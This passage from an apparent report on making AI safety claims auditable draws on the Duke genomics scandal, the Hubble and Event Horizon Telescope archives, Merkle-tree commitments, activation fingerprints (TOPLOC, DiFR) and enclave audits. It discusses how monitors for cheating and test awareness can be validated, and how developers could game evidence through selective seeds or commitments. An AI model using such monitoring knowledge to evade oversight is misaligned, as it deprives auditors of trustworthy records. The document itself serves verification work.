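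For cisplatin, another cancer drug, the gene list was off by one row. For example, numbers from row 98 of the source table appeared under the gene name from row 97. Baggerly and Coombes corrected the shift and tried different selections of cells until they reproduced the published figure exactly. Their corrected analysis accounted for 41 of the 45 genes on the list. The Duke paper had singled out the other four because their role in DNA repair made the result biologically plausible. Two of those four could not have come from these data because the arrays did not measure them.

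A similar error in a table of SAE features would give each feature its neighbour's label. Researchers might miss the error if a wrong label, such as "deception", made a result seem plausible, as the DNA-repair genes did.

Baggerly and Coombes also compared twelve sources that showed which cells the Duke team had treated as sensitive or resistant. For every drug they could check more than once, the sensitive and resistant labels were reversed at least once. In a study of drug combinations, the best single-drug prediction had a reported AUROC of 0.943. Baggerly and Coombes's closest reconstruction reached 0.348, which is worse than chance. When they followed the general method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

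### How the tests reached patients

Duke had opened three trials by the time Baggerly and Coombes published their analysis. The trials enrolled 127 patients in all, according to the US Institute of Medicine's 2012 report *Evolution of Translational Omics*. The tests helped choose drugs for breast cancer in one trial and for lung cancer in the other two. Duke's reviewers had apparently judged the science sound because journals had accepted the papers.

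The National Cancer Institute (NCI), a government agency that funds cancer research, contacted Duke with concerns in September 2009. Duke suspended the trials and asked two outside statisticians to review the tests. During the review, Baggerly examined newly posted data and found that all the samples used to validate two of the tests had the wrong labels. Baggerly sent a report to Duke, but university leaders did not give it to the reviewers, fearing it would "bias" the review. The reviewers concluded that the approach was likely to succeed, even though they could not find a description detailed enough to replicate the findings. The trials resumed in early 2010.

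NCI then requested the data and code for the cisplatin test and could not reproduce the results. It asked for the raw data, and in October 2010 Duke reported that several validation datasets were corrupted. A Duke statistician had found that the drug measurements supplied to NCI differed from the source data. The test's predictions were associated with the incorrect measurements but not with the correct ones. Duke ended two trials in November 2010 and the third in February 2011.

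One corrupted dataset of 133 breast cancer patients from MD Anderson had the correct totals, with 34 patients who had responded to treatment and 99 who had not. A comparison with MD Anderson's records showed that 24 patients had the wrong label, 12 in each direction. These errors cancelled out in the totals, so only a patient-by-patient comparison could reveal them. A hash made after the labels were swapped would not have helped. A checker would have needed MD Anderson's original file or a hash of it.

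The journals retracted the main papers between November 2010 and January 2012. Duke later contacted Potti's 162 co-authors on 40 papers and expected to retract about two thirds of these papers in whole or in part. No co-author had called for a retraction before Duke contacted them.

### Applying the lessons to model internals

Baggerly and Coombes succeeded partly because other institutions had made the original measurements. The cell data came from a public programme, and some of the patient data came from other hospitals. With a closed AI model, the developer usually controls the weights, prompts, labels and activations, so an outsider has no independent data to check them against.

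In response to the case, the Institute of Medicine recommended that researchers who plan to use such a test on patients should:

- confirm it on samples that played no part in its development, without seeing the patients' outcomes first where possible
- deposit the data and metadata in an independently managed database, such as dbGaP
- make the code and the full computational procedure available in a lasting form
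- define the test precisely, including its intended use

It also recommended that researchers "lock down" the procedure (record it and make no further changes) before confirming the test. The Duke team had used different cut-offs for breast and ovarian tumours, so they could not have locked down the whole procedure.

A developer could do the same with a probe by fixing its layer, token position, threshold and counting rule before scoring the final model. This would be too strict for exploratory work, since researchers often discover what to look for by reading transcripts. They could still commit to the final claim and then test it on new transcripts.

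An independent database would be harder to arrange for model internals. Biologists had dbGaP and a public funder that could require them to use it, but AI developers have neither. The Institute of Medicine wanted publicly funded researchers to publish their code, but said companies could instead submit it confidentially to the FDA or describe the procedure in a paper. Confidential submission seems to suit closed AI models better, provided the recipient has the expertise and computing power to rerun the analysis.

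The committee believed its recommendations would have prevented the problems at Duke. That may be optimistic, because journals already required deposits and researchers often didn't comply. Journals could reject a paper, whereas a developer can publish a system card without anyone's approval. A deposit rule for AI would need some other consequence for incomplete records, such as an auditor refusing to endorse the developer's safety claim.

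Some of the most useful precautions are simple. Baggerly and Coombes found that errors often arise when people separate data from their labels, for example by writing 0 and 1 instead of "sensitive" and "resistant". Their group now keeps names attached to rows and columns, lists software versions, and writes reports that contain the code for every result. Senior colleagues read most of these reports and sometimes rerun them. Baggerly and Coombes say this takes extra time at first, but that they often recover it when they modify an analysis months or years later.

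## Astronomy: the Hubble archive and the Event Horizon Telescope

Baggerly and Coombes could reconstruct Duke's training data because the original cell measurements were public. Astronomers routinely rely on public original data. The Hubble Space Telescope's archive offers both raw exposures and processed images, and most papers based on Hubble data now use at least some observations that other people planned. The Event Horizon Telescope, which produced the first image of a black hole in 2019, does not keep its raw recordings. When another team disputed that image in 2022, outsiders could use the published data to test only some of the team's objections.

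### A readable header in every file

Astronomers store most of their data in FITS (Flexible Image Transport System), which NASA describes as the format most widely used in astronomy for moving, analysing and archiving data. A FITS file starts with a header in plain text, and the numbers follow. Most header lines consist of a keyword, a value and a comment after a slash. This invented example describes a processed image:

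```
SIMPLE  =                    T / the file follows the FITS standard
BITPIX  =                  -32 / each value is a 32-bit decimal number
NAXIS   =                    2 / the data form a flat image
NAXIS1  =                 1024 / width in pixels
NAXIS2  =                 1024 / height in pixels
TELESCOP= 'HST     '           / Hubble Space Telescope
DATE-OBS= '2024-03-01'         / date of the exposure
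EXPTIME =                600.0 / exposure time in seconds
CAL_VER = '3.7.1   '           / version of the calibration software
FLATFILE= 'flat_v12.fits'      / file with the sensitivity of each pixel
HISTORY Subtracted background, then divided by flat_v12.fits
DATASUM = '2503531142'         / checksum of the image
CHECKSUM= 'aB3dEf7hJk2mNp5q'   / checksum of header and image together
END
```

A programmer could use the first five lines and the published standard to write software from scratch that reads the image. The HISTORY line is free text about the processing.

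*FITS Standard Version 4 Released* (Leese, 2016) reports that version 4 of the standard made the checksum keywords an official part of the format. Software calculates both checksums by adding up the file's contents as 32-bit numbers. This catches most accidental damage, but it is too weak for a safety archive. Anyone who alters the image can calculate new checksums. Addition also ignores order, so swapping two 32-bit pixels changes neither checksum. Two values in a table of feature strengths could also be swapped undetected, but a cryptographic hash would reveal the change.

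A working group of the International Astronomical Union has had authority over the FITS file format since 1988. The group can extend the format but cannot invalidate existing files, a principle NASA calls "once FITS, always FITS". For example, when the group adopted four-digit years in 1997, files with two-digit years remained valid.

Safetensors, a common format for model weights, also has a readable header that lists each array's name, shape and number format and leaves room for notes. A developer could use it for activations, but would have to add the hash and the processing history. FITS requires little beyond the layout, so a valid file can still mislead readers, as happened in the black hole dispute.

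### Tracing an image back to its exposures

A HISTORY line may be enough for one file, but astronomers often combine many exposures into one image. The International Virtual Observatory Alliance (IVOA), which sets standards for exchanging astronomical data, adapted W3C's provenance format for such cases. *IVOA Provenance Data Model Version 1.0* (Servillat, Riebe and colleagues, 2019) is a late draft of the adapted model. According to IVOA's *Provenance Data Model RFC #2 Page*, a first review ended without consensus and led to a major revision, and the alliance approved the model in April 2020.

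The purpose, in IVOA's summary, is to let any scientist trace the origin of a dataset, a document or even an instrument. For an image made from two exposures, A and B, the record would lead back as follows:

| File | Activity that produced it | What the activity used | Settings on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final image | Combining | Calibrated exposures A and B | Software version, pixel size |
| Calibrated exposure A | Calibrating | Raw exposure A and the reference files | Software version, corrections applied |
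| Raw exposure A | Observing | The observing plan | Date, filter, exposure time |

The model separates the description of a method from the record of each run, much as MIAME does with standard arrays. Thousands of calibration records can link to one description of the program, and each record lists its own inputs and settings.

It is unclear how many observatories use the model. *SDP Provenance metadata model* (2020) proposes extending it for the Square Kilometre Array, a radio observatory under construction in Australia and South Africa, but a proposal is weak evidence of everyday use. For a developer starting an archive, a good header in every file is probably more urgent than a fuller provenance record, because headers take little work and the record can draw on them later.

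### Processing old exposures again

A raw exposure contains errors from the camera. Suppose a pixel records 1,100 counts, of which 100 come from the electronics. The software subtracts those 100, then divides the remaining 1,000 by the pixel's sensitivity relative to other pixels. If astronomers believe the sensitivity is 1.00, the result is 1,000. If a later measurement puts it at 0.98, the correct result is about 1,020.

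The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore, which runs Hubble's science operations, keeps such sensitivity measurements in versioned reference files. The header of a calibrated exposure lists the reference files and software version used to produce it. *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (Shaw, Novacescu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute can apply improvements in software and calibration within weeks. The calibration software is open source, so researchers can also adjust it and process the raw exposures themselves.

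Someone who knew the old sensitivity could correct the pixel above without the raw exposure, by multiplying by 1.00 and dividing by 0.98. Other steps can't be undone, such as averaging several exposures or throwing out pixels hit by cosmic rays. Because the raw exposures are in the archive, nobody has to predict which step will turn out to be wrong.

Probe scores are processed results too, and nobody can apply a better probe to saved scores alone. The probe, its threshold and its calibration set serve the same purpose as Hubble's reference files, so they need version numbers. An archive that adds new scores should keep the old ones. Otherwise, a checker could not tell whether the original claim was wrong or the measurement had changed.

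Researchers use the Hubble archive heavily. STScI's *By the Numbers* counts 1,072 peer-reviewed papers based on Hubble data in 2024. Shaw and colleagues call a paper archival if none of its authors belonged to the team that proposed the observations, and partly archival if this is true for only some of the observations. They say archival papers now appear at more than three times the rate of papers by the original teams, which implies a share of over 75%. Elsewhere in the study they make the weaker claim that the original teams publish less than half as many papers as the archival and partly archival groups combined, which implies a share of at least two thirds. They suspect their definition undercounts archival work, because members of the original teams also return to old data with new collaborators.

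This reuse needs relatively little storage. STScI holds just over 4 petabytes of data from more than twenty missions, about a fifth of what the first Gemma Scope project stored. The archive depends on public money. STScI's *HST Overview and Status* reports that Hubble's budget, which also pays for archiving, has been flat for 15 years while inflation has cut its buying power by about 40%. Grants for Hubble research have fallen from $30 million a year to $12 million.

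Astronomers who win observing time usually get exclusive use of their data for a limited period. STScI cut Hubble's maximum exclusive period from 12 months to 6, and Shaw and colleagues found no obvious effect on how quickly the first papers appeared. AI developers who worry about competitors could ask for a similar delay before others see their archives. A delay would be less useful for protecting private conversations or dangerous capabilities, which don't become harmless after a year.

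### From petabytes to a picture

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is a network of radio telescopes that act together as one instrument almost as wide as the Earth. In April 2017, seven telescopes in five places observed the centre of M87, a galaxy about 53 million light-years away. The resulting image shows a bright ring around a dark centre. The ring is 42 microarcseconds across, about as wide as an orange on the Moon would appear from Earth.

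Each telescope in the EHT records radio waves on hard disks, which staff ship to a computer cluster called a correlator. The correlator aligns the recordings and measures how well the signals from each pair of telescopes match. This measurement, called a visibility, describes one pattern of stripes in the image. Pairs that are further apart measure finer stripes. With enough pairs, adding up the stripes would give the picture. The EHT had so few pairs that many different pictures fit the data, and choosing between them requires assumptions about what an image should look like.

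The data shrink at every step:

| Stage | Approximate size | What happens to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 3.5 PB | Each telescope samples the radio signal |
| Correlator output | 1.4 TB | Only the match between pairs of signals remains, in steps of 0.4 seconds |
| After the first calibration | 16 GB | Software corrects timing errors and merges neighbouring frequencies |
| After the last calibration | 0.24 GB | Software averages over 10 seconds and a whole frequency band |
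| Image | Kilobytes | Imaging software picks a picture that fits |

TechTarget's *How EHT's black hole image data is stored and protected* gives the size of the recordings, and the collaboration's paper *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. III. Data Processing and Calibration* (2019) gives the next three figures. Those three figures also cover 3C 279, a bright quasar that the EHT observed for comparison. Blackburn (2019), in *From Petabytes to a Black Hole Image*, puts the whole reduction at twelve orders of magnitude.

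The collaboration had several groups do the same work so they could catch each other's mistakes. One correlator in Massachusetts and one in Germany each processed half of the frequencies, and they exchanged a few recordings to compare results. Three calibration pipelines, built on different software, then processed the same correlator output. Of 898 possible detections of M87, the pipelines found 771, 753 and 706, and all three agreed on 702. Experts who had not prepared the data reviewed each of five internal versions before anyone used it for imaging. Four teams then made images without seeing one another's results, and all four found a ring.

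To avoid mistaking noise for a signal, the main pipeline also split the frequency band into 32 slices and corrected each slice for the atmosphere using only the other 31. Using a slice's own data could have fitted the correction to random noise and made the signal look stronger than it was. A developer takes a similar precaution by choosing a probe's threshold on one set of transcripts and reporting results on another.

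### The dispute over the ring

Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022) made their own image from the public data and found no ring. In *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, they report a bright core with two smaller features beside it, and a jet like the one other telescopes detect at longer wavelengths.

Miyoshi and colleagues argue that the ring comes from gaps in the data. The EHT had no pair of telescopes at the right distance to measure stripes about 40 microarcseconds apart, which is close to the diameter of the ring. With so few telescopes, even a single point of light produces false bright spots around it, and the first of these is about that far from the point. They say that the collaboration made the problem worse by assuming that all the light came from a very small patch of sky. As evidence, they produced ring-like images from simulated data of a single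 point.

The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration rejected this in a short reply, *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data*. It says that Miyoshi and colleagues misunderstood the data and methods, that the ring appears under a wide range of assumptions, including different patch sizes, and that these data cannot show whether there is a large jet. It also lists four independent analyses that found the ring, by Arras and colleagues, Carilli and Thyagarajan, Lockhart and Gralla, and Patel and colleagues. Carilli and Thyagarajan used hybrid mapping, which alternates between improving the image and improving the calibration. Miyoshi and colleagues used the same general technique, so it alone cannot explain why they found no ring.

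The four analyses are good evidence that the ring does not depend on one team's software. They are weaker evidence against an error in the data, because all four used the same observations, and outsiders received only data that the collaboration had already calibrated.

New observations are more useful for that question. The collaboration observed M87 again in 2018 and reported a ring of about the same size. *A ring-like accretion structure in M87 connecting its black hole and jet* (2023) reports that observations at a longer wavelength show a ring-like structure joined to the base of the jet. It is about 50% larger than the EHT's ring, so this is not an exact replication, but a different network of telescopes observed it. Together these results make a chance artifact much less likely.

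Miyoshi's team has not changed its position. Its follow-up paper, *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024), suggests that the other ring results have the same cause, and compares the team's own image with the longer-wavelength image. The team also challenged the EHT's image of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. The collaboration replied that it had tested its methods on detailed simulated data and found consistent results on two days.

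### What the public data could settle

Anyone could use the 2019 release to test how the image depends on the software, the starting guess or the size of the patch. Other objections concerned steps that came before the release:

| Question | Data needed | Available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ring survive other imaging methods and assumptions? | Calibrated visibilities | Since 2019 |
| Did the calibration introduce errors? | Correlator output, telescope logs and the comparison quasar | Since 2022 |
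| Did averaging hide light far from the centre? | Correlator output | Since 2022 |
| Did the correlators combine the recordings correctly? | The recordings | No |

For the 2019 release, the collaboration averaged each frequency band into a single value, which blurs anything far from the centre of the image. Miyoshi and colleagues calculated that a point of light 5 milliarcseconds from the centre would appear half as bright as it should. The release also left out the comparison quasar 3C 279, so they could not repeat an important part of the calibration. They concluded that the corrections made before the release "cannot be independently verified".

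A safety archive would have the same gap if it contained Anthropic's flagged transcripts but not the calibration set behind the threshold.

The column labels in the files also caused confusion. The columns RR and LL normally hold two polarisations of the radio waves, but Miyoshi and colleagues found that the two values were identical in all 51,119 pairs. The collaboration had combined the polarisations and written the result into both columns so that common software could read the files. It explained this in a separate text file online, but not in the FITS files. It prepared its 2018 data in the same way, according to its *2018 M87 EHT Results* (2024). A developer that stored an average over tokens in a column labelled "activation" would create the same problem, and a later checker might not have the separate explanation.

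Some tests of an image work even if the telescopes' calibration is imperfect. Suppose three telescopes should measure angles of 20° for the pair A–B, 30° for B–C and −10° for C–A, which add up to 40°. A timing error at A might add 15° to the first angle and subtract 15° from the last. The angles become 35°, 30° and −25° but still add up to 40°. Astronomers call this sum a closure phase and use it to compare images with the data without relying on each telescope's calibration. Not every error cancels in the sum, and more than one image can fit the same sums.

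Safety archivists could look for similar quantities. A probe's AUROC, for example, depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if different hardware shifts every score by the same amount.

The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration's *Public Data Release of the Event Horizon Telescope 2017 Observations* (2022) made the correlator output public, together with calibration information from each telescope. Its data record is dated April 28, one week before Miyoshi and colleagues' paper was accepted. The release includes 3C 279, so outsiders can now repeat the calibration from the correlator onwards, though they still cannot repeat the correlation.

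The collaboration says in its reply that it publishes "raw data", but Geoff Crew, who helped lead the correlation work, told TechTarget that the raw data are not saved. The reply presumably refers to the correlator output. An audit rule for AI developers would have to name the files to be kept, because "raw data" could likewise mean transcripts, activations or scores for each token.

### Throwing data away

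The EHT had no affordable way to back up its recordings. Lindy Blackburn, a data scientist on the project, also told TechTarget that they were hardly worth backing up, because the signal from one telescope is essentially noise and only the match between signals from different telescopes matters. Repeating the observations would be simpler than backing them up.

That is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but M87's appearance changes within days, so a new observation cannot show what it looked like in April 2017. A new observation can replicate the finding without showing whether someone processed the original recordings correctly. The only direct check on the correlators was to exchange a few recordings while the disks still held them. A developer could do the equivalent by rerunning a few transcripts before deleting their activations.

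The Square Kilometre Array will have to discard far more. It will produce data too quickly to store it all, so its computers will turn the measurements into images and other products, and the observatory will archive those instead. Astronomers will be unable to recalibrate the original measurements the way they recalibrate Hubble exposures. A processing mistake could be permanent, so it is more important to test the software before the observations and to record its exact version and settings.

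Continuous monitoring of AI models, such as Anthropic's use of probes during Fable 5's post-training, has a similar limitation. The weights keep changing during training, so recomputing a score later requires either the model snapshot or the saved activations from that moment. If the developer kept neither, the score can't be recomputed, just as an image from the Square Kilometre Array can't be remade once the raw data is discarded.

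A developer can still measure the monitor's reliability while it runs. The EHT collaboration tested its imaging methods on simulated sources whose true shape it knew. A developer could similarly insert transcripts containing known examples of cheating or test awareness, along with harmless ones, and count how many the monitor flags. It should archive these test transcripts with their full activations and the monitor's scores, which would take up little space. If the examples resemble what the model did in training, a checker could use them to estimate how much misbehaviour the monitor missed in the data that no longer exist.

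## Cryptographic commitments to weights and activations

Critics of the black hole image could test only what the Event Horizon Telescope's team had released. AI developers usually release less, but they can publish hashes of the files they keep private. If a developer publishes the hashes in 2026 and shows an auditor the files in 2036, the auditor can confirm that nobody has changed them since. Cryptographers call this a commitment because it binds the developer to a file's contents without revealing them. The tools are inexpensive, and some companies already use them to protect downloadable models from tampering. But a developer can still commit to the wrong file or to a flattering selection of files.

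### Committing to a folder of private files

Suppose a safety claim depends on four files: a model's weights, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the prompts and the saved activations. The developer starts by hashing each file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash, and nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same one. At one gigabyte per second, hashing Kimi K2's 2 TB of weights would take about 33 minutes. Saving the same weights in another format changes the hash, so the developer has to keep the exact files it hashed.

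A hash does not hide contents that are easy to guess. If a file contains only a percentage with one decimal place, it has 1,001 possible versions, and an outsider could hash them all to see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it.

The developer then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root:

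```
h1 = hash(weights)        h3 = hash(prompts)
h2 = hash(SAE)            h4 = hash(activations)

h12  = hash(h1, h2)
h34  = hash(h3, h4)
root = hash(h12, h34)
```

Changing any file changes the root. To reveal only the prompts, the developer hands over the prompts, h4 and h12. The checker calculates h3, h34 and the root, then compares that root with the published one. The other three files stay private. In a tree of about a million files, the checker needs only 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes, to check one file. A developer could therefore commit to a million transcripts at once and later show an auditor a few hundred that the auditor chooses.

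A Merkle tree also makes deletion easier. If a user asks the developer to delete a conversation, the developer can erase the text, its activations and the random numbers, and keep only their hashes. Auditors can still check every other file in the tree.

Next, the developer signs the root with a private key, producing a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. The signature shows who made the commitment but not when, because the holder of the key can write any date on it. A public log supplies the date. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Rekor, the log run by the open-source signing project Sigstore, records signing events so that anyone can check a model's signature against it. Such logs are append-only Merkle trees. Anyone who saved an earlier root can check that the log still contains all the old entries, so the operator cannot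 quietly remove one or insert a backdated one.

### Who signs models today

Model Signing, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, combines these steps but uses a signed list of file hashes instead of a full Merkle tree. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version on April 4, 2025, and a formal specification followed in June. According to OpenSSF, the tool works with models of any format or size and with several types of key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that a user verifies a model by entering its location, the signature and the expected signer's identity. Google (2025) says the purpose is to let users confirm that an application runs exactly the model its developers created.

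NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project. NVIDIA marks these models with a badge and explains how to verify them. OpenSSF reports that Google's Kaggle, a platform for sharing models and datasets, has also integrated the system. OpenSSF (2025) thanks people at Intel, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and Red Hat for contributing to the specification, but this does not mean that those companies sign their own models.

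All these uses protect people who download a model. No developer of closed models appears to publish signed hashes of its private weights, let alone of its SAEs or saved activations. The software would probably need little change to sign these files too, since it can sign a set of files in any format.

### Showing that the weights still exist

A developer could publish a hash of the weights and then delete the file. A proof of retrievability is a test that the holder can pass only if it still has the file. In a simple version, the developer divides the weights into blocks and builds a Merkle tree from them. Later, a checker picks blocks at random, and the developer returns them with the hashes that connect them to the root. If 1% of the blocks are missing, a random sample of 460 will include at least one of them about 99% of the time, however large the file is. Smaller losses could escape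 the test, so before building the tree, the developer adds error-correcting data that anyone can use to rebuild a few missing blocks.

This version reveals some of the weights at every test. In more advanced versions, the holder instead sends a short mathematical combination of the requested blocks, disguised so that checkers can verify it without learning their contents.

A 2026 proposal would apply the method to retired models. The developer would register a hash when it archives a model, then regularly post new proofs that anyone could check. The proposal estimates that storing a model of several terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over 30 years with backup copies. That would be well under 0.1% of the training cost. The estimate is plausible, since storing Kimi K2's weights for 30 years would cost between $710 and $17,000 at the Amazon prices used earlier. The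 cheapest service would be inconvenient for regular proofs, because retrieving data can take two days. The estimate seems to leave out the cost of the staff who run the proofs and the auditor who certifies the original file.

For now, outsiders have to rely on promises, such as Anthropic's November 2025 commitment to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers "all models that are deployed for significant internal use moving forward". The words "moving forward" suggest that it excludes older models used only inside the company. Claude Mythos Preview should be covered because Anthropic used it internally, even though only selected partners received it. Anthropic will also keep a report on each retired model, including an interview with the model about its development and use.

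Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 20 retired models, going back to Claude 1.0, and repeats that the company will preserve weights. In its constitution for Claude, a document about the model's intended character and behaviour, Anthropic adds an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal requirement to delete the weights. Anthropic also says there that it will try to preserve them if the company ceases to exist. Neither document gives outsiders a way to check that the weights still exist.

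No other major developer of closed models appears to have made an equivalent promise. When OpenAI (2026) announced it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, it did not mention what would happen to their weights. In a thread titled *Developer api/concern gpt-4* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked the company to publish a policy on this, which is weak evidence that none existed. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi described Anthropic's steps as going beyond anything seen at other AI labs. Open-weight models depend less on such promises because anyone can keep a copy. With a signed hash from the day of release, a checker in 2036 could verify a copy from any source.

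### TOPLOC: keeping the largest activations

Even a tiny rounding difference changes a hash, so comparing saved activations with recomputed ones requires a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the activations change slightly. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents such a fingerprint, developed to check companies that run open models for others.

TOPLOC keeps only the largest activations, because rounding affects small numbers more. Computers store each activation as an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, repeated runs gave the same exponent for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations, but for only 91.5% of all 4,096.

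The method works as follows:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the last layer's activations and finds the 128 largest.
2. It calculates a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value.
3. It stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients at 2 bytes each, plus 2 bytes needed for decoding. That makes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.
4. The checker runs the same text through the model, finds the 128 largest activations, and compares them with the polynomial's values at those positions.

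With two activations instead of 128, the polynomial is a straight line. If the largest activations are 3 at position 1 and 5 at position 2, the line is 1 + 2 × position, and the provider stores only the coefficients (1, 2). A checker who finds 3 and 5 at the same positions has a match. Another model might have its largest activations at positions 2 and 4, with a value of 6 at position 4, which doesn't match the line's value of 9. TOPLOC uses whole-number arithmetic for this step, so the encoding adds no rounding errors of its own.

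For the Kimi K2 audit of 100 million tokens, these fingerprints would take up about 0.8 GB, compared with 1.4 TB for all the activations from one layer.

Ong and colleagues reject a run if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average. Changing the GPU or the attention software altered at most 28 exponents. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos altered at least 67, and using another model at least 125. The method made no errors in their tests, but they chose the thresholds after examining some of the same results, so its error rate on new data could be higher.

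Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues report only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to notice. This is a serious limitation for a safety archive because a checker may need to know which of several similar snapshots produced the activations. The developer should record the hash of the snapshot with the fingerprints.

### DiFR: random projections and replayed tokens

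Karvonen and colleagues developed Activation-DiFR, a fingerprint that often needs less space. The provider and the checker use a shared random seed to generate the same directions. They multiply the activations by each direction, as a probe does, and keep only the resulting scores.

Suppose we score activations by taking their dot product with one direction, (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 1) score 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A faithful rerun might produce (3.01, 0.99), which scores 2.598, while a different model might produce (1, 1), which scores 1.4. One direction is not enough, because (3.8, 0.4) also scores 2.6. Karvonen and colleagues tested 2, 8 and 32 directions.

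They also measured how much storage each method needs to detect a fairly subtle change, in which the provider stores the model's working memory of earlier tokens in 8 bits. The figures below are for near-perfect detection (a score of 0.999 out of 1) from 32 tokens, with false alarms below 1%:

| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR, bytes per token | TOPLOC, bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same type of GPU | 0.31 | 0.63 |
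| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same type of GPU | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different types of GPU | 7.25 | 32 |

The last row is the most relevant to an archive because someone checking a claim in 2036 will probably use different chips. Storing 7.25 bytes per token would add only about 0.7 GB to the Kimi audit.

The example with (3.8, 0.4) also shows that a fingerprint cannot replace a hash, because someone who knows the directions can invent other activations with the same fingerprint. An archive needs the hash to detect edits to the saved activations and the fingerprint to compare them with a new run.

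Neither type of fingerprint shows that the model wrote the text. A developer could write a transcript by hand, run it through the model and store valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues say such methods prove "reconstructability" rather than authentic generation.

The second method, Token-DiFR, tests how the model chose its tokens. To pick a token, the software typically adds random noise to each candidate's score and takes the highest total. If two candidates score 2.0 and 1.9 and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.3, the second wins by 2.2 to 2.1. A checker with the same weights and seed should nearly always pick the same token, and in the tests more than 98% of tokens matched. When the tokens differ, the method measures how far the recorded token's total fell below that of the checker's choice. In this example, the gap would be 0.1 if the recorded token were the first candidate.

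Token-DiFR requires no extra storage beyond the seed and sampling settings. It needed at most 300 tokens to detect that the weights had been reduced to 4 bits, but 1,000 to 5,000 to detect subtler changes. On one model, it could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 across different GPUs, although other ways of combining the scores helped.

A developer could still generate transcripts with a thousand different seeds and archive only the most flattering one. To rule this out, it could commit to the prompt first and then take the seed from a public source of random numbers.

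### Running archived weights inside secure hardware

Both methods require a checker who can run the model, and developers of closed models rarely allow this. Secure hardware could help, because some processors can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key from its manufacturer. This signed statement, called an attestation, shows an outsider which program is running.

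*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a "verifiable clean room" based on such hardware. The auditor supplies the test, the developer supplies the weights, and both agree on the program, which runs in the enclave and releases only the agreed results. For an archived model, the program could also hash the weights and compare the result with the hash the developer registered years earlier.

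Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call this level of access "de facto white-box" because evaluators can run arbitrary tests without copying the weights. In practice, the clean room may be more restrictive, since the developer has to approve each program. An auditor who notices something odd and wants to inspect another layer may need to negotiate again.

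Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested the idea on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, while saving some of its activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the platform, report that the secure hardware made these runs 33% to 38% slower. With that slowdown, the two-hour Kimi run would cost about $130 instead of $95.

Reading the activations caused a larger slowdown than the secure hardware did. The interpretability tool has to turn off a shortcut that lets the GPU replay a recorded sequence of operations. In one set of timings, a run took 0.45 seconds normally, 1.57 seconds with the tool, and 2.17 seconds with both the tool and the secure hardware. McCann-Sayles and Verma think that keeping the shortcut for layers the auditor does not need would avoid some of this slowdown.

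The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken the protection on several earlier types of secure processor. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace that trust by showing that hidden weights produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. But Ong and colleagues calculate that, with one such system, creating and checking a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 41 days.

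### What a valid commitment cannot show

A developer could register a file full of zeros, keep it for 30 years and pass every proof of retrievability. The 2026 proposal therefore depends on an auditor to certify that the file is a real model. That model might still differ from the one customers used. To check, the auditor could compare the file's hash with the hash of the weights on the developer's servers at release, or save some of the public model's answers and later test whether the archived weights reproduce them.

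Replaying answers is harder if the public API doesn't let users control randomness. An auditor doesn't need a seed when the temperature is 0, but Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its API, and earlier versions reject non-default values for recent models. An auditor would need Anthropic to supply the sampling seeds and settings, or to produce answers suitable for replay on request.

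A developer could also present evidence selectively. It could build 480 probes, commit to only one and publish a valid root, or register twelve roots and later mention only the one that suits it. A log that ties each entry to an identity would expose the other eleven roots, provided the developer used the same identity for all twelve. It would be better to commit to the full list of planned tests before running any, and to state how many files the tree contains.

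Records made during a run are harder to alter afterwards. In *Towards Computational Provenance*, Belay (2026) built small arithmetic models whose internal states produce authenticated "receipts" as the models use them. A verifier can then check the order of the states and look for altered or missing records. The system assumes that nobody has compromised the recording software or the secret keys, a strong assumption when the developer controls both. Applying it to a large language model would also require finding suitable internal states, which Belay leaves as an open problem.

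Commitments do not help with mistakes of interpretation, such as concluding that Devbunova's first probe detected test awareness when it actually detected the layout of prompts.

### Renewing old signatures

A signature is convincing only while nobody else can forge it. Digital signatures once commonly used 1024-bit RSA keys, but cryptographers now consider these too weak, and new signatures use longer keys. An archive meant to last 30 years has to allow for today's keys becoming too weak as well.

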